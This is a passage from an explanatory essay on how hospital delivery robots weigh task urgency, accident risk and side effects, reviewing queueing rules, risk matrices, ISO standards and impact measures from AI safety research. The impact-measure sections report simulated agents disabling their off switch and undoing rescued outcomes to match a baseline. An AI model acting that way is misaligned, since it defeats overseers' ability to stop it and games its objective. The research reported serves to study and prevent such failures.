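A strict order delays routine work only slightly when the robot has time to spare. With a critical load of 0.1 and a routine load of 0.05, critical work waits 1.1 units and routine work 1.3, compared with 1.2 for both under first come, first served. Robots that make eight or nine deliveries a day, like those in Moscow, can probably use a strict order with almost no extra delay to routine work. But the critical load may grow if staff mark too many requests as urgent.

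### Letting priority grow with waiting

Routine tasks can wait too long, which is called starvation. In *A delay dependent queue discipline*, Kleinrock (1964) proposed starting each request at zero priority and raising it steadily at a rate set by the request's class. If critical requests gain priority twice as fast as routine ones, linen that has waited 30 minutes has the same priority as antibiotics that have waited 15. A routine request that has waited long enough therefore ranks ahead of a newly arrived critical one.

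Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows and how far apart the classes are. If every minute of waiting does the same harm and tasks take equally long on average, a strict order gives the lowest total even when critical minutes count only slightly more. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of a class's average wait. The last two columns below show the total harm for two different gaps between the classes, with first come, first served set to 100:

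| Rule | Critical wait | Routine wait | Harm if critical counts 2 times as much | Harm if critical counts 20 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict order | 2.5 | 25 | 130 | 21 |
| First come, first served | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Growing priority, rates 2 to 1 | 7.9 | 14.3 | 90 | 65 |

The strict order is worse than having no priorities at all when critical work counts only twice as much as other work, but it is easily the best of the three when critical work counts twenty times as much. By Kleinrock and Finkelstein's formula, the threshold at a load of 0.9 is a factor of ten, above which no choice of growth rates beats the strict order. Antibiotics should therefore come strictly before linen, at 20 to 1, but the blood sample's ratio of 6 to 1 over linen is too low to justify the strict order.

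Growing priority can leave critical requests waiting a long time when the robot is close to its limit. If the routine load rises from 0.3 to 0.39, the robot is busy 99% of the time. Critical requests then wait about 72 units under the 2-to-1 rule, but still only 2.5 under a strict order. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020) proved in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads* that under growing priority, every class's wait grows without limit as the load approaches capacity. With fixed classes, only the lowest class's wait does. They suggest letting the upper classes gain priority with time, but always serving the lowest class after them.

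When more work arrives than the robot can do, some requests will wait indefinitely under any rule. If the critical work alone fits within the robot's capacity, a strict order at least ensures that those requests are routine ones. The routine work then needs another robot or a porter.

A gentler variation is to let routine requests start gaining priority only after a set delay. *High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) shows that critical requests then wait longer on average than under strict priority, but less than if routine requests gained priority from the start. For example, a hospital could promise that linen requests will not compete with medicines for the first hour, but will not wait forever.

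### Interrupting a task in progress

Under Cobham's formula, a critical request waits for the current task to finish, even if that task is routine. The wait would be shorter if the robot could drop routine work instantly and resume it without loss. Assuming that both kinds of task have the same average length and similarly variable durations, the wait for a critical request in the example would fall from 2.5 to about 1.7 units, but each routine task would finish about 1.7 units later.

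Interrupting a task already under way adds extra delay, because the robot has to get back to where it left off. Suppose the robot is 3 minutes into the 10-minute linen run when a request for antibiotics comes in. Finishing the run would delay the antibiotics by 7 minutes and add 140 weighted minutes. Turning away would delay the linen by 12 minutes plus the return time, so under these weights the robot should interrupt the run. With only 30 seconds left, waiting would add 10 weighted minutes and interrupting at least 12, so the robot should finish. A strict order with no tolerance would make it turn away in both cases.

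A planner also has to know when stopping is safe. *CIRRA* (Zhang, Nan and colleagues, 2026) gives each step of a household task one of three labels. The robot can stop an "immediate" step at any time, must continue a "safe point" step until its next safe boundary, and must finish an "uninterruptible" step. On a ward, driving down an empty corridor could be "immediate", mopping could be "safe point", and handing over a blood sample could be "uninterruptible".

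When a new request is not an emergency, the system keeps the existing steps in order and adds the new ones where the robot will already be in the right place. It agreed with the expected decision in 74.2% of 120 written test cases, 30 percentage points more than the best replanning method in the comparison but only 15 more than a language model asked directly. On a real humanoid robot, it interrupted at the correct moment in every trial. Deciding what to do with a new request therefore seems harder than finding a safe moment to stop.

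Stopping a task partway can leave behind something worse than a late task. A half-mopped corridor may be more slippery than the original spill, and a blood sample keeps ageing while the robot carrying it does something else. A task's label should therefore depend on how stopping would leave the ward, as well as on whether the robot can stop its motors safely.

Resuming a task also takes more than remembering the next step. In the navigation benchmark of *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (2026), a robot keeps its progress through an interrupted task but not its earlier position, so it has to work out again where its next goal is. A robot could also undo its half-finished work. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) notes that business-process software has tools for this, but that their use in robotics is largely unexplored.

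Finally, the hospital needs a rule for equally urgent requests. Molina and Santamaria's drones put the newer request first. That makes sense when an operator changes a command, but on a ward it could make the robot repeatedly abandon one patient's antibiotics to fetch another's. Within the critical class, it is safer to finish the delivery in progress unless the new request is clearly more urgent.

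## How can a robot count the harm it might do while working?

The scheduling rules so far compare delays, which a planner can estimate in advance. Accidents are less predictable, because the robot may or may not knock someone over on the way to the pharmacy. The usual way to put delays and accidents on one scale is to multiply the probability of an accident by its severity, a number for how bad it would be. The result is the expected harm, the average harm per trip over many trips.

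Suppose the ward robot knocks a patient over on 1 trip in 5,000, and the hospital sets the severity at 200,000 weighted minutes. The expected harm is 200,000/5,000 = 40 weighted minutes per trip. If driving slowly halves the probability, it reduces the expected harm by 20 weighted minutes per trip. That outweighs the 3 weighted minutes of delay that slow driving adds to the linen run, but not the 105 it adds to the antibiotics run. Slowing down with the antibiotics would be worthwhile only if the severity were above 1,050,000 weighted minutes.

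A hospital that finds this unacceptable could impose a speed limit near people as a hard constraint. But it may not trust the severity figure itself. The antibiotics have a weight of 20 per minute, so a severity of 200,000 makes knocking over a patient as bad as delaying the antibiotics by 10,000 minutes, or about a week. Few people would know whether that severity is too high or too low.

### Why multiplying grades can mislead

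Accident probabilities are hard to know too, so safety engineers often replace both numbers with grades and look up the combination in a table called a risk matrix. Organisations use these tables in areas as different as terrorism and highway construction. However, Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that little research had rigorously tested whether the tables improve decisions.

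One common shortcut is to multiply the two grades. Suppose the hospital grades probability from 1 (under 1 in 10,000 trips) to 4 (over 1 in 100), and severity from 1 (under 100 weighted minutes) to 4 (over 10,000). Each grade in between covers a tenfold range. With some made-up figures, three accidents compare as follows:

| Accident | Probability per trip (grade) | Severity (grade) | Grades multiplied | Expected harm |
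|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scuffing a wall | 1 in 50 (4) | 150 (2) | 8 | 3 |
| Clipping a drip stand | 1 in 500 (3) | 2,000 (3) | 9 | 4 |
| Knocking over a patient | 1 in 5,000 (2) | 200,000 (4) | 8 | 40 |

The grades put the drip stand first, although its expected harm is a tenth of the patient's. They also rate scuffing a wall as serious as knocking over a patient. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example of a US military standard producing this kind of reversal, called risk inversion, for hazards such as a fuel leak.

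The multiplication fails because the grades are ordinal: they show which accident is worse, but not by how much. The hospital could just as well number its top severity grade 10 instead of 4, which would raise the patient's score from 8 to 20 and put it first without any change in the ward. Adding the grades makes more sense when each grade stands for ten times the one below, but here it gives all three accidents a score of 6. The top severity grade also has no upper limit, so accidents with severities of 20,000 and 200,000 get the same grade.

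Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices but lists Cox's objection that they can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. He finds them useful for keeping a workshop on track and directing attention to the highest priorities. That seems reasonable for a group of people, who can see that the patient belongs at the top of the list and overrule the score, but a planner would act on the score as given. The planner also has to trade risk against time, and a score of 8 doesn't correspond to any number of minutes.

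### What the safety standard requires

ISO 13482, the safety standard for robots of this kind, doesn't supply the missing numbers. The edition in force as of June 2026, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but its clause on risk estimation contains no severity scale. Manufacturers have to design a suitable method for each case and validate any numerical values they use. In 2014, ISO also noted that there were no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on matters such as how hard a robot can hit someone before causing pain or injury.

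ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the planned second edition, goes further. It has separate clauses on determining severity, probability and the possibility of avoiding harm. An annex shows how to use these estimates to set the required reliability of a safety function, such as an emergency stop. The estimates aren't meant for choosing which corridor a robot should take. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025 but had not published it by June 2026.

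The two editions also differ in what counts as harm. The 2014 edition covers pets and property where appropriate, while the draft is primarily about human safety. Neither covers robots that are medical devices. ISO (2019) provides worked risk assessments for a high-risk and a low-risk servant robot, and advises that a robot that serves food and also dispenses medication should meet both machinery and medical-device standards. It assumes that the manufacturer is fully responsible for what the robot does autonomously. A manufacturer that wants its planner to weigh possible accidents against delay therefore has to decide for itself how severe each outcome is and take responsibility for the results.

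### Planning for the moment something breaks

A robot can limit the harm from a failure it can't prevent. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *Failing Gracefully*, give the example of a robot carrying a bottle of hot water past someone in a hallway. It can hold the bottle on the side away from the person, so nobody gets burned if it drops the bottle. A no-go zone around the person would also work, but would leave the robot less room to move.

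Their planner chooses a path, a sequence of robot positions x₁ to x_T, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σₜ [ V(xₜ, xₜ₋₁) + w · Σⱼ Σᵢ Pₜ(xₜ, eᵢ, rⱼ | failure) · S(eᵢ, rⱼ) ]

V is the cost of moving from one position to the next. The rest is the safety cost, multiplied by a weight w. The safety cost covers every pairing of a hazardous part of the robot, rⱼ (its body, the object it carries, or that object's contents), with a person or thing it could harm, eᵢ. For each pairing, P is the probability of harm if a failure happens at that moment, and S is the severity. Hot coffee has a higher S than iced water, even if the robot is equally likely to spill either.

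P doesn't include the probability of a failure, because Nguyen and colleagues treat failures as inevitable. The safety cost is therefore not an expected harm in the sense used above, and w has to account for how often failures happen. If one gripper drops things ten times as often as another, its w should be ten times as large. The sum also runs over time steps, so dividing the same movement into twice as many steps would roughly double the safety cost without changing the distance the arm travels. A value of w that suits one robot may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same robot with different planning software.

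The estimate of P for a dropped object uses a box around the object and a box around each thing it might hit, both viewed from above. If the dropped object started higher, P is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the area of the smaller box. A cup held half over a laptop scores 0.5, but one held just beside it scores zero, even though the cup could still bounce or roll into the laptop.

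They tested the formula in FailBench, their simulator for robot failures. It can disable or loosen a joint, distort a sensor, weaken a grip or cut the power, and it records what the robot then hits and how hard. The reported experiment used only dropped objects. A robot arm had to pick up a green object from a table and place it on a blue one. Red objects nearby had a severity of 10 and white ones a severity of 2. With w set to 1, the four paths scored as follows:

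| Path | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Total | Observed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The observed harm comes from 60 simulated runs per path. In each run, the arm had a 25% chance of dropping the object at a random moment.

Path 2 has the lowest total cost but did the most harm. Path 3's total cost is only 0.012 higher, and it did 93% less harm. The planner would switch to path 3 once 1.359 + 0.363w is lower than 1.280 + 0.430w, which happens when the weight w is above 0.079/0.067, or about 1.18. Path 3 then has the lowest total cost until w reaches about 4.7, after which path 4 does. The weight was simply set to 1, so raising it by 18% would have changed the planner's choice from path 2 to path 3.

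The error in the predicted harm was larger than any error in the weight. The predictions for the four paths differ by a factor of less than two, while the observed figures differ by a factor of about 20. If the observed figures replaced the predictions in the formula, path 3 would score better than path 2 at any weight above about 0.015.

Raising the weight can't correct a prediction that puts two paths in the wrong order. The formula rates path 1 as slightly safer than path 3, but path 1 did eight times as much harm. A planner choosing between only these two would take path 3 with a weight of 2 and path 1 with a weight of 20, so the more cautious setting would cause more damage. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric estimate is too simple. One possible reason is that it assumes a dropped object falls straight down, when an object dropped by a moving arm also travels sideways.

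Each observed figure is also based on very few accidents, since a 25% chance over 60 runs gives about 15 drops per path. The four averages fit total severities of 84, 50, 6 and 4 over 15 drops. If that is how they arose, paths 3 and 4 differ by a single hit on a white object, which is not a meaningful difference. Path 3 also never hit a red object, but a path that hits one on nearly one drop in five could go 15 drops without doing so, and one such hit would have raised path 3's average from 0.4 to about 1. Path 2 is still probably more dangerous than path 3, because it must have hit red objects seven or eight times if each drop hit at most one thing.

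The experiment scored four ready-made paths, so it doesn't show how well a robot would plan with this formula. The method also requires the robot to know what every nearby object is and how easily it could be harmed. Harm to anything missing from the list of severities, like the vase in the office, counts as zero.

### Unequal costs in failure prediction

A robot can also watch for trouble while it drives, and slow down or stop when an accident seems likely. In *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, Ferzana (2026) trained models to predict whether a simulated robot would run into trouble within the next five seconds. The robot drove across a 20-metre-square arena with eight round obstacles 2,000 times.

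Ferzana gave each kind of trouble a score: 1 for straying more than 3 metres from the direct route, 5 for a near miss (coming within 0.8 metres of an obstacle), and 25 for a collision. During training, each example had a weight of 1 plus twice its score. A near miss therefore counted 11 times as much as an uneventful example, and a collision would have counted 51 times as much.

For an ideal predictor, the choice of such weights changes when the robot raises the alarm but not the probability it estimates. If failing to warn of a near miss is 11 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should raise the alarm whenever the probability of a near miss is above 1 in 12, or about 8%. With equal weights, it would wait until the probability passed 50%.

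The results for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features of the situation, fit this account:

| Training method | Severe events caught | False alarms | Cost of missed events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No severity costs | 85.1% | 14.3% | 1,940 |
| No severity costs, different alarm threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% | 1,044 |
| Fixed costs | 98.5% | 33.3% | 313 |
| Costs that depend on context | 99.5% | 40.4% | 160 |
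| Context-dependent costs and risk sensitivity | 99.8% | 49.9% | 82 |

The false-alarm column gives the share of uneventful moments that set off the alarm. This share rises with every improvement in catching severe events. Changing the alarm threshold alone, without severity costs, achieved about half the improvement that fixed costs did.

The context-dependent versions raise the cost of an event when the robot is moving fast, its sensors are unreliable or an obstacle is close. The cost of a near miss can rise from 5 to as much as 20. The last version also raises the cost multiplier from 1.5 to as much as 6. A near miss could then have a training weight of 1 + 6 × 20 = 121, compared with 8.5 in the calmest conditions.

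To test whether this improved the predictions, Ferzana set the alarm thresholds so that both the fixed and fully context-dependent versions had about 33% false alarms. The context-dependent version then caught 98.6% of severe events and the fixed version 98.4%. Nearly all of the context-dependent version's apparent advantage had come from raising the alarm more often. The fixed costs didn't improve the model's ability to distinguish danger from safety either. The chance that it scored a random moment before trouble higher than a random uneventful one fell slightly, from 94.3% to 93.4%.

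A better model made much more difference. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, caught 99.8% of severe events without any severity costs. Its reported precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of only about 1.4%. Severity costs change how cautious a predictor is without making it better at predicting accidents. Similarly, a larger w could make the robot arm's planner more cautious but couldn't correct its predictions of where the object would land.

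The exact penalties seem to have mattered little, since logistic regression still caught 96% of severe events with a much flatter scale of 1, 2 and 5. Making the penalties depend on context helped most in the third of cases with the most open space, where the share of severe events caught rose from 76.8% to 97.3%. Ferzana had emphasized nearby obstacles most, but when obstacles were close, both the fixed and context-dependent versions caught almost everything.

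False alarms would be a bigger problem in use than these percentages suggest. Ferzana tested on a sample in which 43% of moments came before some kind of trouble, but in the full simulation only about 8% did. At that rate, roughly four out of five alarms from the fixed-cost logistic regression would be false, and each false alarm could make the robot slow down unnecessarily.

The main simulation contained no collisions because the controller always kept the robot far enough from the obstacles. Every severe event in the results above was a near miss, and the collision cost of 25 was never used. Ferzana therefore ran another 600 episodes with a weaker controller, 108 of which ended in a collision. The share of collision warnings the model caught rose from 85.0% without severity costs to 96.6% with fixed costs and 98.4% with context-dependent costs. False alarms rose from 23.5% to 41.3% and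 then to 79.9%. With context-dependent costs, a robot that slowed down at every alarm would drive slowly most of the time, and Ferzana considers fixed costs more practical for most uses.

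## Can a general measure of side effects replace a list of harms?

A list of severities like the one Nguyen and colleagues use covers only the harms that somebody thought of. Researchers hoped to replace the list with an impact measure, which penalizes the robot for changing its surroundings in general. The robot should then leave the vase alone even though nobody mentioned vases. The idea relies on people having already arranged most rooms the way they want, so that a large change the task doesn't need is more likely to be bad than good.

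The robot still has to change some things. As Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out, a robot can cross a room without breaking a vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the task's reward instead of forbidding change:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

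The baseline is the state that the robot compares the present state with, d is the distance between the two, and β sets the size of the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the few seconds the robot saves by walking through the vase, but not the reward for making the omelette.

### Counting what the robot can no longer reach

The simplest d asks whether the robot could still get back to the baseline. Breaking one vase makes that impossible, and so does breaking a hundred, so the robot pays the maximum penalty for the first vase and has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, looks at every possible state s instead:

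d = (1/N) × Σₛ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

N is the number of states. In the basic version, R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s, and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R(x, s) is γⁿ, where n is the number of steps needed and γ is slightly below 1, so making a state slower to reach counts as a partial loss.

Suppose a room has two vases, each either intact or broken, which gives four states. While both are intact, the robot can reach all four by breaking neither vase, either one, or both. If it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach two of the four states, so d is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so d is 3/4 = 0.75.

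The same counting works for any number of vases, and breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2ᵏ. The first vase adds 0.5 and the second 0.25, but the tenth adds less than 0.001, so the penalty barely discourages a robot that has already broken nine from breaking another. The penalty is also the same for a vase and a patient's hip if the robot's model records each only as intact or broken. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value more, but somebody has to choose the weights, which is much the same job as writing the list of harms.

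### Keeping other goals within reach

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea as attainable utility preservation. The designer gives the robot some extra goals, which can be random. The robot doesn't pursue them, but it estimates how well it could achieve each one after an action a, written Qᵢ(a), and after doing nothing for a moment, written Qᵢ(∅). The penalty is the total difference, scaled by what the robot could achieve anyway:

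penalty = λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(∅)

Here λ does the same job as β. Suppose there are three extra goals (putting flowers in the vase, reaching the pharmacy and reaching the linen cupboard) and each has a value of 0.9 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase lowers the first value to 0 and changes the other two by 0.01 each. The changes add up to 0.92, and the values if the robot does nothing add up to 2.7. Turner and colleagues set λ to 0.67, which makes the penalty 0.67 × 0.92 / 2.7, or about 0.23. A sidestep that changes each value by 0.01 has a penalty of about 0.007.

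Random goals can work because breaking an object makes many different goals harder to achieve, including ones nobody has mentioned. In a test with a crate that the robot could push into a corner, five random goals were enough.

The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. A penalty for losses alone would not discourage a robot that expects someone to switch it off from disabling the switch, which would let it achieve far more. Gains therefore count even when a robot becomes better at something useful, which nobody minds.

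### What should "doing nothing" mean?

Both measures need a baseline, and each of the usual choices can encourage bad behaviour:

| Baseline | What the robot compares the present with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The room as the robot found it | It stops other people from changing things |
| Inaction | The room if it had never acted | It undoes the good its task achieved |
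| Stepwise inaction | The room if it had skipped its latest action | It doesn't undo harm it has already set in motion |

Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the first problem, called interference, with a simulated sushi restaurant. A dish moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so a robot that compares the present with the starting state takes the dish away to prevent this.

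The second problem is offsetting, in which the robot undoes its own work to return to the baseline. In one example, a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end of a belt. The baseline is what would have happened if the robot had never acted, and in that case the vase would have broken. The rescued vase therefore counts as a departure from the baseline, so the robot collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. On a hospital ward, the equivalent would be a robot that delivers a patient's antibiotics and then takes them away.

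Stepwise inaction avoids both problems because it penalizes each action only once, when the robot takes it. But if the robot drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it hits the ground, it would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot is never penalized. To catch delayed effects like this, the planner has to simulate the future with and without the latest action, assuming that the robot does nothing afterwards.

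Even this doesn't prevent every side effect. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues describe a robot that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no reason to close it. They recommended going back to a comparison with inaction from the start, which gives the robot a reason to undo such effects. In 2018, nearly the same team had favoured the stepwise version.

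Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) proposes using the task reward to prevent bad offsetting. If the robot earns its reward only while the vase is safe, it no longer gains by putting the vase back. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) raises three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the robot ignore other harms. Many tasks have no single finished state to reward. And a robot that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

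### Results on small grids

The early experiments used gridworlds, which are small boards on which a simulated robot moves one square at a time. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues tested the sushi belt, the vase on the belt, and a box that the robot could push either into a corner or somewhere it could still be moved. Discounted relative reachability gave these results:

| Test | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
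|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Passes | Puts the vase back | Passes |
| Box | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The simpler measure, which depends only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, failed the box test with every baseline. Any movement of the box is irreversible in that test, so the measure penalized pushing it into the corner no more than pushing it aside.

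For each penalty, the researchers chose the β that gave the best results on a score that was hidden from the robot and measured what the designer really wanted. A hospital has no such score for choosing β. If it had one, it could use that score as the robot's objective and wouldn't need the penalty.

Turner and colleagues ran five tests in 2019, and attainable utility preservation passed all of them when the robot had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model disabled its off switch. A robot using relative reachability also disabled the switch, and it put back the vase it had rescued. Turner and colleagues could produce both failures by changing their own method. With a plain inaction baseline, the robot put the vase back, and when only losses counted, it disabled the switch. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tests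 with a stepwise baseline and a penalty for gains. The baseline and the treatment of gains therefore seem to explain the difference better than whether a method counts states or goals.

Exact calculations also become impractical as the number of states grows. Relative reachability needs a figure for every pair of states, so ten times as many states means a hundred times as many figures. In the 2020 study, the exact method ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes and three coins. A robot using a neural network to approximate the measure left 1.04 side effects per game, compared with 3 for a robot with no penalty.

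### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. A simulated robot earns points for building patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns earn it no points, but they are fragile, and the test measures side effects by the damage to them. Some levels also contain generators that keep producing yellow cells at random.

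Wainwright and Eckersley tried a basic penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the removal task without generators, a moderate penalty reduced the damage score from 0.27 to 0.19, but task completion also fell from 76% to 70%. With generators, even a smaller penalty raised the disturbance to the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the robot tried to stop new cells from appearing. When the robot only had to find the exit, the smallest penalty cut its success rate from 64% to 6.7% without reducing the damage. Hospital wards also change constantly without any action by a robot, so this penalty would probably do badly there too.

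Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. The number of possible states rose from dozens to billions, yet they used only one extra goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration. They compared it with the same learning method without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without a penalty | Reward |
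|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells nearby | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, random generators | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

This is the best evidence that a general measure can work outside a toy example. The robot avoided much of the damage without any information about green cells, and it earned more reward in two tasks. But the tests used the same levels it had trained on, usually eight per run, and side effects tended to increase when it trained on more levels. A robot trained with the basic starting-state penalty also did less damage in the removal task and in the one with extra green cells, although it earned less reward. It usually earned no reward where there were generators.

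Using four or eight extra goals worked less well than using one, although more goals had helped on the small grids. Turner and colleagues couldn't fully explain this difference.

### Why the measure still needs human judgement

A small change can do more harm than a large one. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller receives a penalty for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that makes a little toxic waste over one that makes a lot of harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because both kinds of waste have the same penalty per kilogram.

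Suppose the robot on the ward can get past a bed by moving two empty chairs or by moving the patient's call button out of reach. Basic relative reachability gives both options a penalty of zero, because the robot could put everything back. It can therefore miss the harm that a reversible change does to other people. In this case, the patient can't call a nurse while the button is out of reach.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these methods, gives a more extreme example. A robot's movements might shift the orbits of the planets slightly over a billion years. That change would be far larger than killing everyone on Earth if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Naiff and Goel conclude that any useful measure depends on which changes people care about.

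They still see a reason for optimism, because people who disagree about whether an invasion was good can agree that it changed a lot. It may therefore be easier to learn what counts as a large change than to learn everything people value. A robot can also be cautious by treating a change as large if anyone would consider it large. This approach could plausibly help a robot avoid disasters, but it helps less with changes involving call buttons, which most people wouldn't consider large.

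Setting the size of the penalty is also hard. Suppose the robot can save two minutes by pushing a walking frame aside. Counting only the current task, this saves 2 × 20 = 40 weighted minutes on the antibiotics run, but only 2 on the linen run. With a penalty of 10 weighted minutes, the robot pushes the frame aside when carrying antibiotics and goes around it when carrying linen. With a penalty of 1, it pushes the frame aside on both runs, and with a penalty of 50, on neither. The designer therefore has to convert a loss of reachable states into minutes of delay, which is no easier than setting a severity.

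A cautious designer can start with a λ so large that the robot does nothing, then lower it until the robot becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range may be narrow, so the next reduction could take the robot straight from idle to dangerous. In SafeLife, a λ of 0.1 worked, 0.5 made the robot more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving.

Small actions can also have large, unpredictable effects. A robot that holds up a nurse for ten seconds may change the timing of everything she does for the rest of the shift. If the measure counts all of those changes, almost any movement gets a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the robot's action, instead of comparing two exact futures. In 2021, they knew of no method that did this.

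### Harm the robot allows

A penalty measured against inaction also misses the harm of doing nothing, which matters for ranking tasks. Suppose the ward robot stays at its charger for an hour while the antibiotics wait. By the hospital's weights, the delay amounts to 60 × 20 = 1,200 weighted minutes. But the side-effect penalty is zero, because the robot's behaviour matches the baseline. In the formula for attainable utility preservation, every term becomes |Qᵢ(∅) − Qᵢ(∅)|. Delivering the antibiotics usually has a small penalty, since it changes the ward. A robot guided only by the penalty would therefore usually leave them undelivered, and it would have no reason to take them before the linen.

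The researchers intended this. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues wrote that bad outcomes of the default course of events don't count as side effects, because the robot didn't cause them. A reader of Vika's post asked whether letting someone die should count as a side effect. Vika replied that if someone dies while a robot sits undeployed, the death isn't part of the robot's impact. The baseline is meant to filter out events the robot didn't cause, so that the robot has no incentive to interfere with them.

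This is no problem for tasks that already have a weight. Fetching the antibiotics has a weight of 20, so the robot does it unless λ is very large. But a general measure was meant to cover what the designer forgot, and with an inaction baseline it covers only harm the robot causes. The robot is penalized if it knocks over a drip stand that nobody listed, but not if it drives past a patient who has fallen or a spill that nobody has reported, and no weighted task in the queue covers those cases either.

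Raising λ makes the robot less likely to help, because it increases the penalty for acting while the penalty for waiting stays at zero. Wainwright and Eckersley noted that a stepwise baseline may favour inaction when safety requires action. In their example, a car's driver decides that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive option.

### Would another baseline fix this?

A designer could replace inaction with a sensible routine. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as the routine for a car. In the comments on Vika's post, Alex Turner suggested training a simpler policy to represent what normally happens.

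Suppose the routine on the ward is first come, first served, and the linen request came first. In the baseline, the linen arrives at minute 10 and the antibiotics at minute 22. A robot that stays at its charger now departs from the baseline, so the missing antibiotics can count against it. But a robot that improves on the routine by taking the antibiotics first also departs from the baseline, because the antibiotics arrive 10 minutes earlier and the linen 12 minutes later. A measure that counts only losses penalizes the robot for the later linen and gives no credit for the earlier antibiotics, while a measure that counts every change penalizes it for both. The new order saves 188 weighted minutes, but calculating this requires the weights of 20 for the antibiotics and 1 for the linen, which a general measure doesn't contain. The hospital also has to write a routine that is safe in every situation,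 which is the same specification problem.

Lindner and colleagues mention another option, a 2017 proposal by Armstrong and Levinstein whose baseline is a world in which nobody ever switched the AI on. This can differ a lot from a world in which the robot is present but idle. If a porter would have brought the antibiotics at minute 25, a robot that accepts the job and doesn't do it leaves the patient worse off than the baseline, so the measure counts the omission. But the robot then needs a model of what the porters would have done. The measure also doesn't penalize the robot for delivering at minute 25 when it could have delivered at minute 12. And if the hospital employs fewer porters because it has robots, the comparison may become less demanding every year.

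A starting-state baseline would count the patient's decline as a change, so the robot would have a reason to prevent it. But the robot would also have a reason to stop patients from eating lunch, as in the sushi restaurant example.

A different approach drops the comparison with inaction and measures what people are able to do. The future-tasks reward, as *Be Considerate* (2021) describes it, instead gives the robot a bonus for each goal that it could still reach itself, so a patient's recovery matters only if it affects what the robot can do.

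*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) instead bases the robot's objective on people's long-term power, or roughly what they are able to achieve. Under this objective, a patient's death from untreated sepsis counts as a loss whether or not the robot acted. But the objective may give the robot a reason to interfere, for example when a patient refuses a treatment that would keep more options open. People could also come to rely on the robot too much, so the proposal has it plan as if it might break down at any step.

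### Where the methods stand in 2026

The gridworld and SafeLife results date from 2018 to 2020, and none involved a physical robot. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on attainable utility preservation but lets any scoring function replace the learned values Qᵢ. It also adjusts λ during use, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This addresses one of the hardest practical problems, setting the size of the penalty. But somebody still has to choose the scoring function, and the guarantee can't cover harms that the function doesn't measure.

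Nguyen and colleagues returned to a list of severities for physical robots. A hospital could combine the two approaches by listing the harms it knows about and adding a small general penalty for the rest. The penalty would have to be small enough that a robot carrying antibiotics still pushes a chair aside. The task weights would still have to account for the harm caused by delay.

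## Why do weights fixed in advance go wrong?

Somebody has to choose the task weights before the robot starts work, whether the hospital relies on a list of harms, a general penalty or both. These weights can be wrong for several reasons, which call for different remedies. Measuring more carefully helps if a weight is slightly off, but not if the objective omits something.

### Leaving something out

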